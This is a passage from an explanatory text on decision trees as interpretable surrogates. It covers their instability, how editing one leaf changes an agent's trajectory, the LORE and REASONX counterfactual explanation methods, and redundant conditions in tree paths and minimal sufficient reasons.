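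Both trees in this example make the same predictions, so only the diagram is unstable. Often the predictions change too. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a physics text, notes that trees grown from slightly different samples perform equally well when the samples are large, but can vary greatly when the samples are small.

In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis fitted a tree to half of the records in a study of sarcoma, a type of cancer, and then refitted it to all of them. The first tree had a depth of 4 and used five features, while the second had a depth of 2 and used two features. A doctor who had learned to work with the first tree would have had to learn a new one.

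Bertsimas and Digalakis's solution is to fit many trees to random resamples of the early data and many more to resamples of the full data. They measure the distance between two trees by pairing their paths and comparing each pair's ranges and predictions. From the second group, they prefer trees that predict well and are close on average to those in the first. In the sarcoma study, the trees chosen this way before and after the new data used the same features and differed only in one threshold, which moved by about 7% of its feature's range.

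Across six medical datasets, the most stable tree on the trade-off curve was 38% closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate one was, and its AUC was 4.6% lower. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The stable trees were also smaller, averaging 43.5 nodes instead of 55.9. However, the distance measure can exaggerate instability. In the example with 100 records, only one of the two trees contains the path "slow, so don't brake", so the measured distance between them is above zero even though they always make the same decision.

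*Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) reports that trees optimised as a whole were generally slightly more stable than trees grown greedily when the training data varied, but that noise in the feature values affected both kinds similarly. It also warns that stability alone is little evidence of a good tree, since a tree with a single test may come out the same each time it is trained and still be inaccurate.

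Observers who can query a black box can also collect more data at each split. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same test. The match rate was 52% with 2,000 samples per split and 67% with 20,000, so a third of the nodes still differed. With an older method by Breiman and Shang, the rate rose only from 22% to 25%, because generating new samples deep in the tree is difficult with that method. Someone with only a log of an agent's behaviour cannot request more samples.

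### Decisions come apart, but trips do not

An agent's action affects which state it meets next, so editing one leaf can change which states reach the others. Suppose each second accelerating adds 2 m/s to the example vehicle's speed, braking removes up to 8 m/s, and coasting leaves the speed unchanged. The vehicle then moves for one second at its new speed. It starts on a dry road, 60 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 14 m/s. The table compares the original tree with one in which the designers have changed leaf 5 from coasting to braking, which looks cautious.

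| Second | Original tree | Leaf 5 changed to braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 m, 14 m/s: accelerate | 60 m, 14 m/s: accelerate |
| 1 | 44 m, 16 m/s: coast | 44 m, 16 m/s: brake |
| 2 | 28 m, 16 m/s: coast | 36 m, 8 m/s: accelerate |
| 3 | 12 m, 16 m/s: brake | 26 m, 10 m/s: accelerate |
| 4 | 4 m, 8 m/s: brake | 14 m, 12 m/s: brake |
| 5 | 4 m, stopped | 10 m, 4 m/s: coast |
| 6 | 4 m, stopped | 6 m, 4 m/s: coast |
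| 7 | 4 m, stopped | 2 m, 4 m/s: coast, then collide |

The original vehicle stops 4 metres short of the obstacle. The edited one slows down early, speeds up again, and arrives near the obstacle at 4 m/s, where it coasts under leaf 2 and collides. The edit changed the action only in the states of leaf 5, as the sum over leaves guarantees. The edited vehicle collides because it reaches leaf 2 while still moving, whereas the original reached leaf 2 only after stopping.

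An edit can also have no effect on a trip, as on a wet road, where the vehicle never enters leaf 5. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) uses this fact to search for good tree policies. Its algorithm runs a candidate tree from a starting state and records the states it visits. If moving a threshold would not send any of those states down a different branch, the new tree must produce the same trip, so the algorithm skips it. On cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this cut the number of trees it had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000.

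Finding a good policy is harder than imitating one because the best action in one leaf can depend on the actions chosen in others. When a tree imitates an agent, the best prediction for a leaf is the agent's most common action there, whatever the other leaves predict. Ciocan and Mišić (2018), in *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, study trees that decide when to stop a changing process and collect a reward, such as when to exercise a financial option. If the action in one leaf is to stop, any trajectory that reaches it never gets to later leaves, so the value of stopping in those leaves depends on the earlier choice. They prove that choosing the best actions is NP-hard even when all the tests are fixed. A small tree is still manageable, since five leaves with two possible actions each allow only 32 combinations.

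The best action for a leaf can depend on how the agent got there. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, three states share a leaf. The second state is 90% likely after one history, the third is 90% likely after another, and the best action differs between the two histories. A tree with a single action in that leaf has to be wrong for one of them. To describe paths as well as single decisions, Bewley and Lawry's method estimates how likely the agent is to move from each leaf to each of the others.

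## How does a tree say why a decision was made and what would have changed it?

Each path of a decision tree is a rule, so the paths that lead to the same action can be joined into one rule for that action. Two of the example vehicle's leaves predict braking, so its braking rule has two parts:

*Brake if (the distance is under 20 and the speed is at least 5) or (the distance is at least 20, the speed is at least 15 and the road is wet).*

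Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, in which "or" joins groups of conditions and "and" joins the conditions within each group. Each group is the path to one leaf. Coasting also has two groups, and accelerating has one. Bewley and Lawry note that this form allows two kinds of explanation. A factual explanation gives the conditions that led to the decision, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the decision.

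### Reading the reason from the path

Suppose the vehicle is 30 metres from an obstacle, moving at 18 m/s on a wet road. It brakes, and the factual explanation is the path to leaf 4: the distance is at least 20 metres, the speed is at least 15 m/s and the road is wet. The same explanation holds for every state in the leaf, so a reader also learns that the vehicle would brake at 80 metres or at 25 m/s. State and colleagues report the coverage of each such rule, which is the estimated probability that a case satisfies all its conditions. A rule with low coverage explains few other decisions.

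Long paths often test the same feature more than once. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*, Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide when a racing car should stop for new tyres, then fitted a tree to its decisions. On lap 10 of a simulated race, the path to "no pit stop" had 11 conditions, including four on the gap to the car behind and two on tyre wear. Joining the conditions on each feature into one range, such as a gap between 1.8 and 6.39 seconds, leaves seven. That is still a lot to take in, and some of the seven may be unnecessary. Thomas and colleagues thought that a tree should be only four to six levels deep to be comprehensible.

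Replacing a path's numbers with words can also make it easier to read. In *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees*, Stepin, Alonso and colleagues divide each feature's range into terms such as "low" and "high", then choose the term whose range overlaps most with the condition. If the vehicle's distances run from 0 to 100 metres and "low" means under 50, "under 20 metres" becomes "low". But someone who relied on that wording would expect the vehicle to brake at 40 metres and 10 m/s, when it actually accelerates.

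People who ask why the vehicle braked often want to know why it braked instead of doing something else. Stepin and colleagues cite findings from cognitive science that human explanations are contrastive, which means they answer "Why P rather than Q?", where the alternative, Q, is called the foil. A factual explanation has no foil, so it doesn't show which of its conditions separates braking from accelerating and which separates braking from coasting.

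State and colleagues avoid the word "counterfactual" because it has a different meaning in causal statistics. A counterfactual read from a tree describes what the model would output for a different input, not what would have happened on the road.

Finding a counterfactual for a neural network requires a search. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell published a widely used method that searches for the input closest to the original that produces the desired output. A tree makes this much easier because its leaves list every alternative, and a program can compare them all.

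### LORE: a tree around one decision

Bewley and Lawry took the idea of using a tree for both kinds of explanation from *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2019). The method in that paper, LORE (local rule-based explanations), explains a single decision by a black box that the user can query as often as necessary. It generates cases similar to the one in question, fits a tree to the black box's decisions on them, and extracts the explanations from that tree.

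A genetic algorithm invents the cases. It starts with 1,000 copies of the original case, *x*. In each of ten rounds it selects the fittest cases, swaps feature values between some pairs, and replaces some values with others drawn from the data. When it is looking for cases that receive the same decision as *x*, the fitness of a case *z* is

$$\mathbf{1}[b(z)=b(x)] + \bigl(1 - D(x,z)\bigr) - \mathbf{1}[z=x],$$

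where *b* is the black box and *D* is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term rewards getting the same decision, the second rewards similarity, and the third penalises exact copies, which would otherwise always win. A second run rewards cases that receive the opposite decision. Together the two runs produce a balanced sample that is dense near the boundary where the decision changes. Random sampling around *x* may put very few cases there.

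Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next steps with a loan applicant who is 22 years old, works as a clerk, has an income of 800 and owns no car. The bank's black box refuses the loan, and LORE fits this tree around the decision:

```
Is age at most 25?
├── yes: Which job?
│        ├── clerk:    Is income at most 900?
│        │             ├── yes: DENY
│        │             └── no:  GRANT
│        └── employer: Is age at most 17?
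│                      ├── yes: DENY
│                      └── no:  GRANT
└── no:  Is income at most 1,500?
         ├── yes: Does the applicant own a car?
         │        ├── yes: GRANT
         │        └── no:  DENY
         └── no:  GRANT
```

The factual rule is "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny". To find the counterfactuals, LORE counts how many conditions the applicant does not meet on each path that ends in "grant".

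| Path to "grant" | Conditions the applicant breaks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income over 900 | Income | 1 |
| Age over 17 and at most 25, employer | Job | 1 |
| Age over 25, income at most 1,500, owns a car | Age, car | 2 |
| Age over 25, income over 1,500 | Age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths to a different decision on which the applicant fails the fewest conditions, so it reports that the applicant would get the loan with an income over 900, or as an employer. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, also turns each rule into a specific case by changing only the features that fail a condition, each just enough to meet it. For the income rule, this gives a 22-year-old clerk with no car and an income slightly above 900.

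In 2019, Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME, whose local models are linear. They used three datasets (census incomes, German credit records and the COMPAS data) and three black boxes (a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine). Among other things, they measured how often the local model agreed with the black box on the case being explained. LORE did better in six of the nine combinations. Its largest lead was on COMPAS with the random forest, at 94.1% against 82.6%, and its largest deficit was on census incomes with the neural network, at 91.8% against 99.8%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since researchers have developed many variants of LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists more than a dozen, including LORE.

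LORE's reasons could also vary from run to run, because the cases it invents are partly random. Guidotti and colleagues explained each case ten times and compared the features in the resulting rules. The average overlap (features in both rules divided by features in either) ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. LORE's overlap was higher than that of Anchors, a rival rule-based method, in all nine combinations, but an applicant who asked twice could still get different reasons for the same refusal.

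### LORE's successors

A later version of LORE addresses this instability by drawing several samples around the case, fitting a tree to each and merging the trees into one. It also lets the user list features that cannot change, and discards any counterfactual rule that would change them. For example, if the loan applicant cannot become an employer, the only counterfactual left is the one with the higher income.

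*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) applies LORE's procedure to images. It uses a neural network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and can turn such lists back into pictures. LORE's procedure runs on these lists, and any list that a second network classifies as unrealistic is rejected. Because the tree's rules refer to numbers that people can't interpret, the user doesn't see the rules but sees pictures that satisfy them, some that the black box puts in the same class as the original and some that it puts in another.

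*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) also fits its tree to a compressed version of the data, but looks for counterfactuals among real training cases. It finds the cases for which the tree makes a different prediction, ranks them by similarity to the original, and selects those whose rules require the fewest changed conditions. The user receives these cases along with the rules. Because the cases are real, they avoid combinations that could never occur.

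Bouyahia and Kalogeratos convert an ordinary local tree into a small neural network with the same splits, then adjust the network to match the black box more closely. The network's gradual boundaries can fit a smooth black box better than hard thresholds can. However, a gradual boundary has no exact point at which the decision changes, so a condition like "an income over 900" becomes less precise.

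State and colleagues, two of whom helped create LORE, treat explanation as a series of queries to a tree. Their tool, REASONX, represents paths, cases and the user's own requirements as linear inequalities and finds the values that satisfy them all, so a user can leave parts of a case unspecified. For example, a user may know that the example vehicle is travelling at 18 m/s and is 30 metres from an obstacle, but not whether the road is wet. The user can then learn that the vehicle brakes on a wet road and coasts on a dry one. At 10 m/s and 10 metres from the obstacle, it brakes whether the road is wet or dry.

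### The smallest change for an agent

LORE's sampling relies on querying the black box, which an observer with only a log cannot do. Bewley and Lawry instead fit one tree to the whole log and search its leaves for the smallest change. The user first chooses a foil, such as "accelerate" or "any action except braking". (For a continuous action, the foil is an inequality, such as a steering angle above 10 degrees.) The method then finds the nearest state in every leaf that matches the foil. If a leaf's box runs from *l* to *u* along some feature, and the actual value is *s*, the nearest value is

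$$s' = \min\bigl(\max(s,\,l),\,u\bigr).$$

A feature keeps its value if that value is already inside the box, and otherwise moves to the closer edge. If the box has no edge in some direction, the method uses the lowest or highest value in the log instead.

Bewley and Lawry choose the leaf that requires changes to the fewest features, and break ties by the shortest straight-line distance. They compute this distance after dividing each change by the feature's range in the log, so that metres and metres per second are comparable.

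For the vehicle 30 metres from an obstacle at 18 m/s on a wet road, suppose that the log's distances span 100 metres and its speeds span 30 m/s. The road counts as 0 when dry and 1 when wet, so its range is 1. Three leaves predict something other than braking:

| Leaf | Action | Nearest state | Features changed | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Coast | 20 m, 5 m/s, wet | 2 | √(0.10² + 0.43²) ≈ 0.44 |
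| 3 | Accelerate | 30 m, 15 m/s, wet | 1 | 3/30 = 0.10 |
| 5 | Coast | 30 m, 18 m/s, dry | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

Leaf 2 is excluded because it requires two changes. Leaf 3 is closer than leaf 5, so the explanation is "the vehicle would accelerate if its speed were below 15 m/s". The state in the table lies exactly on this boundary, where the vehicle still brakes, so a program that needs a state in which the vehicle accelerates has to subtract a tiny amount from the speed. State and colleagues build this adjustment into their tool.

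If the user asks why the vehicle did not coast, leaf 3 no longer qualifies, and the answer becomes "it would coast if the road were dry". The alternative the user asks about (the foil) therefore determines whether speed or the road appears to be the reason for braking.

Users may also want to vary something other than the state. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work on what an agent would do with a different goal, and itself studies which other actions would have led to a better outcome. A tree that only predicts one agent's actions cannot be used to answer either question, because it contains no information about other goals or outcomes.

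Counterfactual explanations of agents are still fairly rare. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) mentions earlier researchers who fitted trees with small models in their leaves to a robot's decisions and derived counterfactuals from those trees. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games. The racing agent is an exception, since Thomas and colleagues trained it in the Mercedes Formula One team's race simulator.

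### Why the action changed

An observer who watches an agent over time may want to know why it switched from one action to another. Bewley and Lawry reject the next state as an uninformative foil, even though the agent did act differently there, because it includes every change that took place, whether or not it mattered.

In the earlier trip on a dry road, for example, the vehicle accelerated when it was 60 metres from the obstacle at 14 m/s. A second later it was 44 metres away at 16 m/s, and it coasted. With the next state as the foil, the explanation would be that the distance fell to 44 metres and the speed rose to 16 m/s, even though only the speed mattered and it only had to reach 15 m/s.

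The ordinary minimal counterfactual can also give a false explanation, because it ignores the direction in which the agent moved. Suppose the vehicle is 21 metres behind a car on a wet road, travelling at 14 m/s, and it accelerates. The nearest state in which it would brake has a gap below 20 metres, a normalised change of 0.01. Reaching 15 m/s would also make it brake, but that is a larger change of 0.033. The car in front then pulls away, and a second later the vehicle is 25 metres behind at 16 m/s and brakes. It would be false to say that it braked because the gap fell below 20 metres, since the gap grew.

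The conditions of a counterfactual can also be insufficient. If a region with some other action lies between the foil state and the next state, the agent could meet the stated conditions without taking the new action. Bewley and Lawry avoid both problems by requiring the tree to predict the new action everywhere in the smallest box that contains the foil state and the next state. Among the states that meet this requirement, they choose the one closest to the starting state. For the vehicle behind the car, this gives the right explanation, that it braked because its speed reached 15 m/s.

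We can join these explanations with "then" to describe a longer sequence. On the dry-road trip, the vehicle started coasting because its speed reached 15 m/s, then started braking because the distance fell below 20 metres, then coasted again because its speed fell below 5 m/s. Bewley and Lawry implemented the search only for agents with two features, because finding the permitted region is harder with more features.

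### When the nearest change is impossible or useless

The smallest change to the input that would change the decision is sometimes impossible to make. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues' 2018 paper, a person is 26, so "age at most 25" is closer than "age over 30", but the person cannot get younger. Counterfactuals that people can act on are called actionable. Methods usually find them by letting the user specify which features cannot change, as the later version of LORE does.

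A counterfactual that the affected person can't act on can still inform someone else. In one of LORE's examples, a model trained on the COMPAS data rates a Black defendant as high-risk, and the counterfactuals show that the rating would be lower if the defendant were over 40 or white. The defendant can't act on the second, but Guidotti and colleagues point out that it could help a judge discover that the system is biased. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis applies here too, because a surrogate may test race when the black box relies on something correlated with it. Someone with access to the black box can check by querying it again with only the defendant's race changed.

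Observers of an agent usually want to understand its decisions rather than obtain different ones, so it matters less to them whether anyone could change the features in a counterfactual. "It would coast if the road were dry" is informative even though no driver can dry the road. A bigger problem arises when a counterfactual changes one feature but keeps others at values that could not occur with it. When Thomas and colleagues asked what would have made their agent stop for soft tyres on lap 10, the answer was 4.503 more laps. They observe that this leads to lap 14, when the winner of the real race stopped for soft tyres. But the agent decides once per lap, so half a lap has no meaning, and four more laps would also have worn the tyres and altered the gaps to other cars, which the counterfactual left unchanged.

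REASONX can rule out some impossible combinations of feature values because users can add known relationships between features. Suppose the vehicle's log also recorded a safety margin, *m* = *d* − 2*v*. Unless the user added this equation, a counterfactual could lower the speed but leave the distance and margin unchanged, which is impossible. But the relationships have to be linear, so the tool could not enforce "time to the obstacle equals distance divided by speed" in the same way.

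### When distance measures disagree

Which state is nearest depends on the distance measure, and no measure is right for every purpose. The usual measures all select the same state within a single box, but they can disagree about which box is closest. When the user asks why the vehicle didn't coast, Bewley and Lawry's method selects the dry road in leaf 5, because that changes only one feature. Straight-line distance alone would select leaf 2, which is 0.44 away, over leaf 5, which is 1 away. The explanation would then be that the vehicle would coast if it were under 20 metres away and slower than 5 m/s. Adding up the normalised changes also favours leaf 2, at about 0.53.

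Bewley and Lawry rank leaves first by how many features must change to reach them, because shorter explanations are easier to state. Straight-line distance does not favour short explanations, and a count alone cannot separate two leaves that each need one change. The drawback of their rule is that it always ranks one enormous change above two tiny ones.

Stepin and colleagues measure distance by the tree's conditions instead of its features. The distance between two paths is the share of the tree's distinct conditions that appear in one path but not the other. The vehicle's tree has eight conditions, counting each branch of each test separately. The path to leaf 4 differs from the path to leaf 5 in two of them (wet and dry), and from the path to leaf 3 in three. By this measure the closest alternative to braking is coasting on a dry road, whereas Bewley and Lawry's method selected accelerating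 at a lower speed.

The arrangement of the tree can affect this measure too. Leaf 2 differs from leaf 4 in five of the eight conditions, but in the equivalent tree that tests speed first, the corresponding figure is six. Bewley and Lawry's measure avoids this problem because it depends on where the actions change in the state space, which is the same in equivalent trees.

Their measure depends on the range of values the observer recorded. For the vehicle 21 metres behind a car at 14 m/s, the smallest change that would have led to braking was one metre less distance, because one metre out of a range of 100 is a smaller change than 1 m/s out of 30. If the recorded distances had spanned only 25 metres, the same metre would have counted as 0.04, and the explanation would have switched to speed, at 0.033, even though the vehicle's policy was the same.

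Stepin and colleagues criticise LORE for treating tied counterfactuals as equivalent, but when their own measure produces a tie, they pick one at random. Another response is to show several counterfactuals. REASONX can search for a set that are close to the original case but different from one another. For the braking vehicle, a user who saw both "slower than 15 m/s" and "on a dry road" would understand leaf 4 better than someone who saw only one.

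### When the counterfactual fails on the black box

A counterfactual read from a surrogate tree always changes the tree's prediction, but it may not change the black box's. Guidotti and colleagues tested this for their method, LORE, by running the counterfactual cases through the black boxes. The tree and the black box agreed on 77.7% of these cases for the German credit data and 86.9% for COMPAS. More than a fifth of the loan applicants who followed the advice would therefore not have got the predicted result. The alternative they tested, based on Wachter and colleagues' approach, did worse, with 31.2% agreement on the credit data and 80.4% on COMPAS. It also required far more changes on the credit data, breaking an average of 14.8 conditions compared with LORE's 1.5.

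Minimal counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to errors in the surrogate because they stop just past one of its boundaries. CART put the example vehicle's distance threshold at 20 metres, but any threshold between the records at 16 and 24 metres would have fitted the data equally well. A counterfactual at 19.9 metres falls in the middle of this gap, where the observer has no evidence about what the vehicle does. A state further inside the new leaf would be a safer example, although it would no longer be the smallest change. Bewley and Lawry suggest plotting the region around a counterfactual so that a reader can see how close it is to other actions.

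A tree's explanations can be even less reliable for actions the agent rarely takes. The tree that Thomas and colleagues fitted to their racing agent agreed with it on 92.6% of decisions in 100 simulated races. But the agent stayed out on 93.3% of those decisions, so a model that never predicted a pit stop would have scored higher. The tree predicted a stop for soft tyres 13 times and was wrong every time, and it missed all 58 occasions when the agent did choose them. Thomas and colleagues took the small size of their counterfactuals, which changed 1.63 features on average, as a sign of fidelity. But a small change to the tree's input does not show whether the agent would respond, and the results for soft tyres give little reason to trust the "4.503 more laps".

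An observer who can query the black box should test each counterfactual before showing it, as the later version of LORE does. An observer who has only a log can instead check whether the agent took the foil action in similar recorded states. REASONX also lets the user restrict the search to leaves where the surrogate's estimated fidelity is above some level, such as 95%. The search may then find no counterfactual, which is better than finding one that is probably wrong about the black box.

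A counterfactual that works today can fail after the black box is retrained. An applicant might raise their income above 900 and find that the bank's new model requires 1,000. The tool by State and colleagues lets users search for a change that succeeds under two models at once, such as last year's and this year's, but it cannot guarantee that the change will succeed under future models.

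## Is the path to a leaf the shortest correct reason?

The example vehicle brakes when it is 30 metres from an obstacle at 18 m/s on a wet road. The path to leaf 4 gives three conditions: the distance is at least 20 metres, the speed is at least 15 m/s and the road is wet. The distance condition is unnecessary because a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s or more on a wet road brakes at any distance. If the obstacle were nearer than 20 metres, the only remaining test would be whether the speed is at least 5 m/s, and the vehicle would pass it and brake.

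The other two conditions are both necessary, because the vehicle would accelerate if it were slower than 15 m/s and coast if the road were dry.

The vehicle's other four paths have no unnecessary conditions. The path to leaf 5 has the same distance and speed conditions as the path to leaf 4, but it needs both, because a fast vehicle on a dry road brakes when the obstacle is near. The diagram doesn't mark this difference, so a reader has to follow other branches to find it.

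### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give exact definitions for this problem. Let *x* be the state to explain, *f* the tree's prediction and *S* a set of features. Then *S* is a sufficient reason if, for every state *z*,

$$\bigl(z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x).$$

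A set of features *S* is a sufficient reason for a prediction if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if removing any feature from *S* would lose the guarantee. Izza and colleagues call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values while the rest stayed fixed. It includes only the features, whereas a counterfactual also gives their new values.

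For the vehicle at 30 metres, the only minimal sufficient reason is speed and road together. There are two contrastive explanations, speed alone and road alone. The sufficient reason needs both features because it must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it included none from one of them, changing the features in that explanation would change the prediction while the features in the reason stayed the same.

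A state can also have several minimal reasons. At 10 metres from an obstacle and 18 m/s on a wet road, the vehicle brakes under leaf 1. Its distance and speed together guarantee braking, but so do its speed and the wet road. The path to leaf 1 gives only the first reason because it never tests the road. No condition on that path is redundant, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that the vehicle would stop braking if the obstacle were further away.

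"The speed is 18 m/s and the road is wet" is a correct reason, but it covers fewer states than "the speed is at least 15 m/s and the road is wet". Izza and colleagues therefore also define path explanations, which use only the path's own conditions. They call a path redundant if it tests a feature that the guarantee does not need.

This definition counts whole features, so it misses some unnecessary conditions. In the equivalent vehicle tree that tests speed first, one path to braking requires a speed under 15, a distance under 20 and a speed of at least 5. Both features are necessary, so the path is not redundant by this definition, even though the vehicle would also brake at higher speeds. Izza and colleagues leave widening such ranges to future work.

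### Why even the smallest tree can have redundant paths

Paths contain redundant conditions partly because a tree applies exactly one rule to each state. The vehicle brakes if it is near an obstacle and moving at 5 m/s or more, or if it is fast and the road is wet. Both reasons hold for a fast vehicle near an obstacle on a wet road, but the tree can place that state in only one leaf. That leaf is leaf 1, so the path to leaf 4 includes the condition "at least 20 metres" to keep the two regions separate.

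Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions, every exact tree has a path with more tests than the shortest correct reason needs. Their example is a function that is true when at least one of *m* yes-or-no inputs is true. For instance, an agent might brake whenever any of *m* warning lights is on. The tree has to test one light first. If that light is on, the path ends with braking. If it is off, the tree has to test another, and so on until the last one. The path on which only the last light is on has *m* tests, although that light alone guarantees braking. This is true for any order of the lights, so a better learning algorithm would not help.

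With ten lights, the paths to braking have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 tests, 55 in total, when ten would be enough, one per path. How often a user sees a long path depends on the agent's surroundings. If each light is independently on half the time, the longest braking path applies to one state in 1,024. If the lights rarely come on, all ten paths are about equally common among the braking states, and the average explanation has more than five tests.

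*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) describes a similar case, in which either of two pairs of conditions is enough for the agent to act. On one path through the paper's four-input tree, two of the four conditions are unnecessary. By contrast, an agent that brakes when exactly one of two conditions holds has no redundant paths, because each of the four paths needs both conditions.

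### How common redundancy is

Izza and colleagues looked for redundant paths in three groups of trees. The first group was 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every tree had at least one redundant path. But eight of them have only three leaves, so a single redundant path makes up 33% of the tree's paths. A tree in the opening chapter of the 1984 book that introduced CART has four paths, two of which have three conditions where two would be enough.

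For the second group, they trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a commercial package for optimal trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) often grew much deeper trees, even with pruning. The third group came from papers on OSDT and GOSDT, two algorithms that search for trees that best balance few errors with few leaves.

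| Trees | Redundant paths | Typical share of unnecessary features in a redundant path |
|---|---|---|
| 24 published examples | 11–80%, median 33% | About a third |
| IAI, 67 datasets | 32.1% on average | About a quarter |
| ITI, 67 datasets | 46.9% on average | About a quarter |
| Four OSDT and GOSDT trees | 55–75% | About a third |

The 2020 paper gives the same two averages for 80 datasets, so it is unclear exactly how many trees the averages cover. It lists results for 30 of the datasets, and the table's typical shares for IAI and ITI come from these. The median rate of redundant paths among those 30 was 32% for IAI and about 52% for ITI, but the rates varied widely. With IAI, 86% of the paths in a tree for rating cars were redundant, while none of the 61 paths in a tree for recognising handwritten digits were. The result for digits is surprising because the 2022 paper argues that trees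 without redundancy are extremely unlikely in practice.

In an IAI tree, a path has at most six tests, so a redundant path typically has only one or two unnecessary features. On average, redundant paths covered 20.1% of the possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. Izza and colleagues conclude that the trees cannot give short explanations for the vast majority of cases, but this is true only of the worst trees, where redundant paths covered up to 89% and 98% of the inputs.

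Deep trees can have much more redundancy. On a thyroid dataset, ITI produced a path with 40 tests that reduced to reasons with five or six features. Some of the reduction in such trees comes from repeated tests of the same feature rather than from irrelevant features. On a census income dataset with only 12 features, one path had 16 tests, so it must have tested some features more than once. It reduced to eight features.

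The results for OSDT and GOSDT matter most to the case for trees, because people who want interpretable models often recommend sparse, optimal trees. One OSDT tree predicts whether x has won a finished game of noughts and crosses. Marques-Silva goes through its eight paths and finds unnecessary features in six. On the worst path, x does not hold the centre, top-left or bottom-left square but does hold the other two corners. Those two corners are enough for the tree to predict a win, so three of the five features (60%) are unnecessary. (Two corners do not win a real game, but the reason only has to guarantee the tree's prediction, and this tree is 83% accurate.)

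Four trees are too few to establish a typical rate, and two of them were trained on artificial logic problems. A tree from BinOCT, another optimal method, had a rate of only 28% on one of the same problems. But the proof about warning lights shows why optimisation does not remove redundancy. These algorithms penalise extra leaves, and even the smallest exact tree can have paths with unnecessary conditions.

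### Removing the unnecessary conditions

Izza and colleagues give a simple repair. The program takes one feature on the path and lets it have any value. It then searches the tree from the top, following every branch that the remaining conditions allow. If the search reaches a leaf with a different prediction, the program restores the feature's conditions. Otherwise it drops them for good. It then moves to the next feature. For the path to leaf 4, the steps are:

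| Feature allowed to vary | What the search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Braking at leaf 1 and leaf 4 only | Drop the condition |
| Speed | Coasting at leaf 2, if the vehicle is near and slower than 5 m/s | Keep the condition |
| Road | Coasting at leaf 5, if the obstacle is far and the road is dry | Keep the condition |

One pass is enough because dropping a condition only lets more states in, so a feature that was necessary earlier cannot become unnecessary later. Checking one path takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for IAI, compared with 70 seconds for training, and 0.29 seconds for ITI, compared with 0.1 seconds for training.

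*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) uses the same procedure to find a general reason for a prediction. The procedure starts from the path to any leaf with that prediction, rather than from a particular case, and drops conditions one at a time.

Shortening a path takes little computation because a program can quickly check whether a set of conditions guarantees a tree's prediction. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this check takes polynomial time for a tree but is co-NP-complete for a multilayer neural network, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Someone who wants guaranteed reasons therefore has a practical motive to prefer trees, even if the paths are too long.

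The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. If the vehicle drove only on wet roads, a speed of at least 15 m/s would by itself be a sufficient reason for braking. Izza and colleagues also translate the search into logical rules, to which users can add facts such as the road always being wet. The search still takes polynomial time if these facts have a simple if-then form.

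The method also needs adjusting for agents with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Guaranteeing exactly the same angle could require many conditions that make little practical difference. Marques-Silva therefore treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

### A minimal reason may not be the smallest

The repair guarantees that every remaining feature is necessary, but a different set of features might give a shorter reason. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs trees in which one input has exactly two minimal reasons, one with the first *n* features and the other with the remaining *p*. If *n* is 3 and *p* is 20, a program that starts by dropping one of the three will end with the 20-feature reason instead of the 3-feature one. One ten-test path in the ITI trees had 39 minimal reasons, each with two to four features.

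Finding the smallest reason is NP-hard, even for a single tree. A program can quickly list all the contrastive explanations, because each leaf with a different prediction gives at most one. It then has to find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each explanation, and covering problems like this are hard in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves that the problem is NP-hard by translating another covering problem, about choosing a few points in a network that reach all the others, into a question about trees.

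This matters less for trees that people can read. After repeated conditions on the same feature were combined, the racing agent's path to "no pit stop" had conditions on at most seven features, so a program could check all 128 subsets. Marques-Silva also points out that NP-hardness describes the worst case, and that modern solvers handle many practical problems of this kind well.

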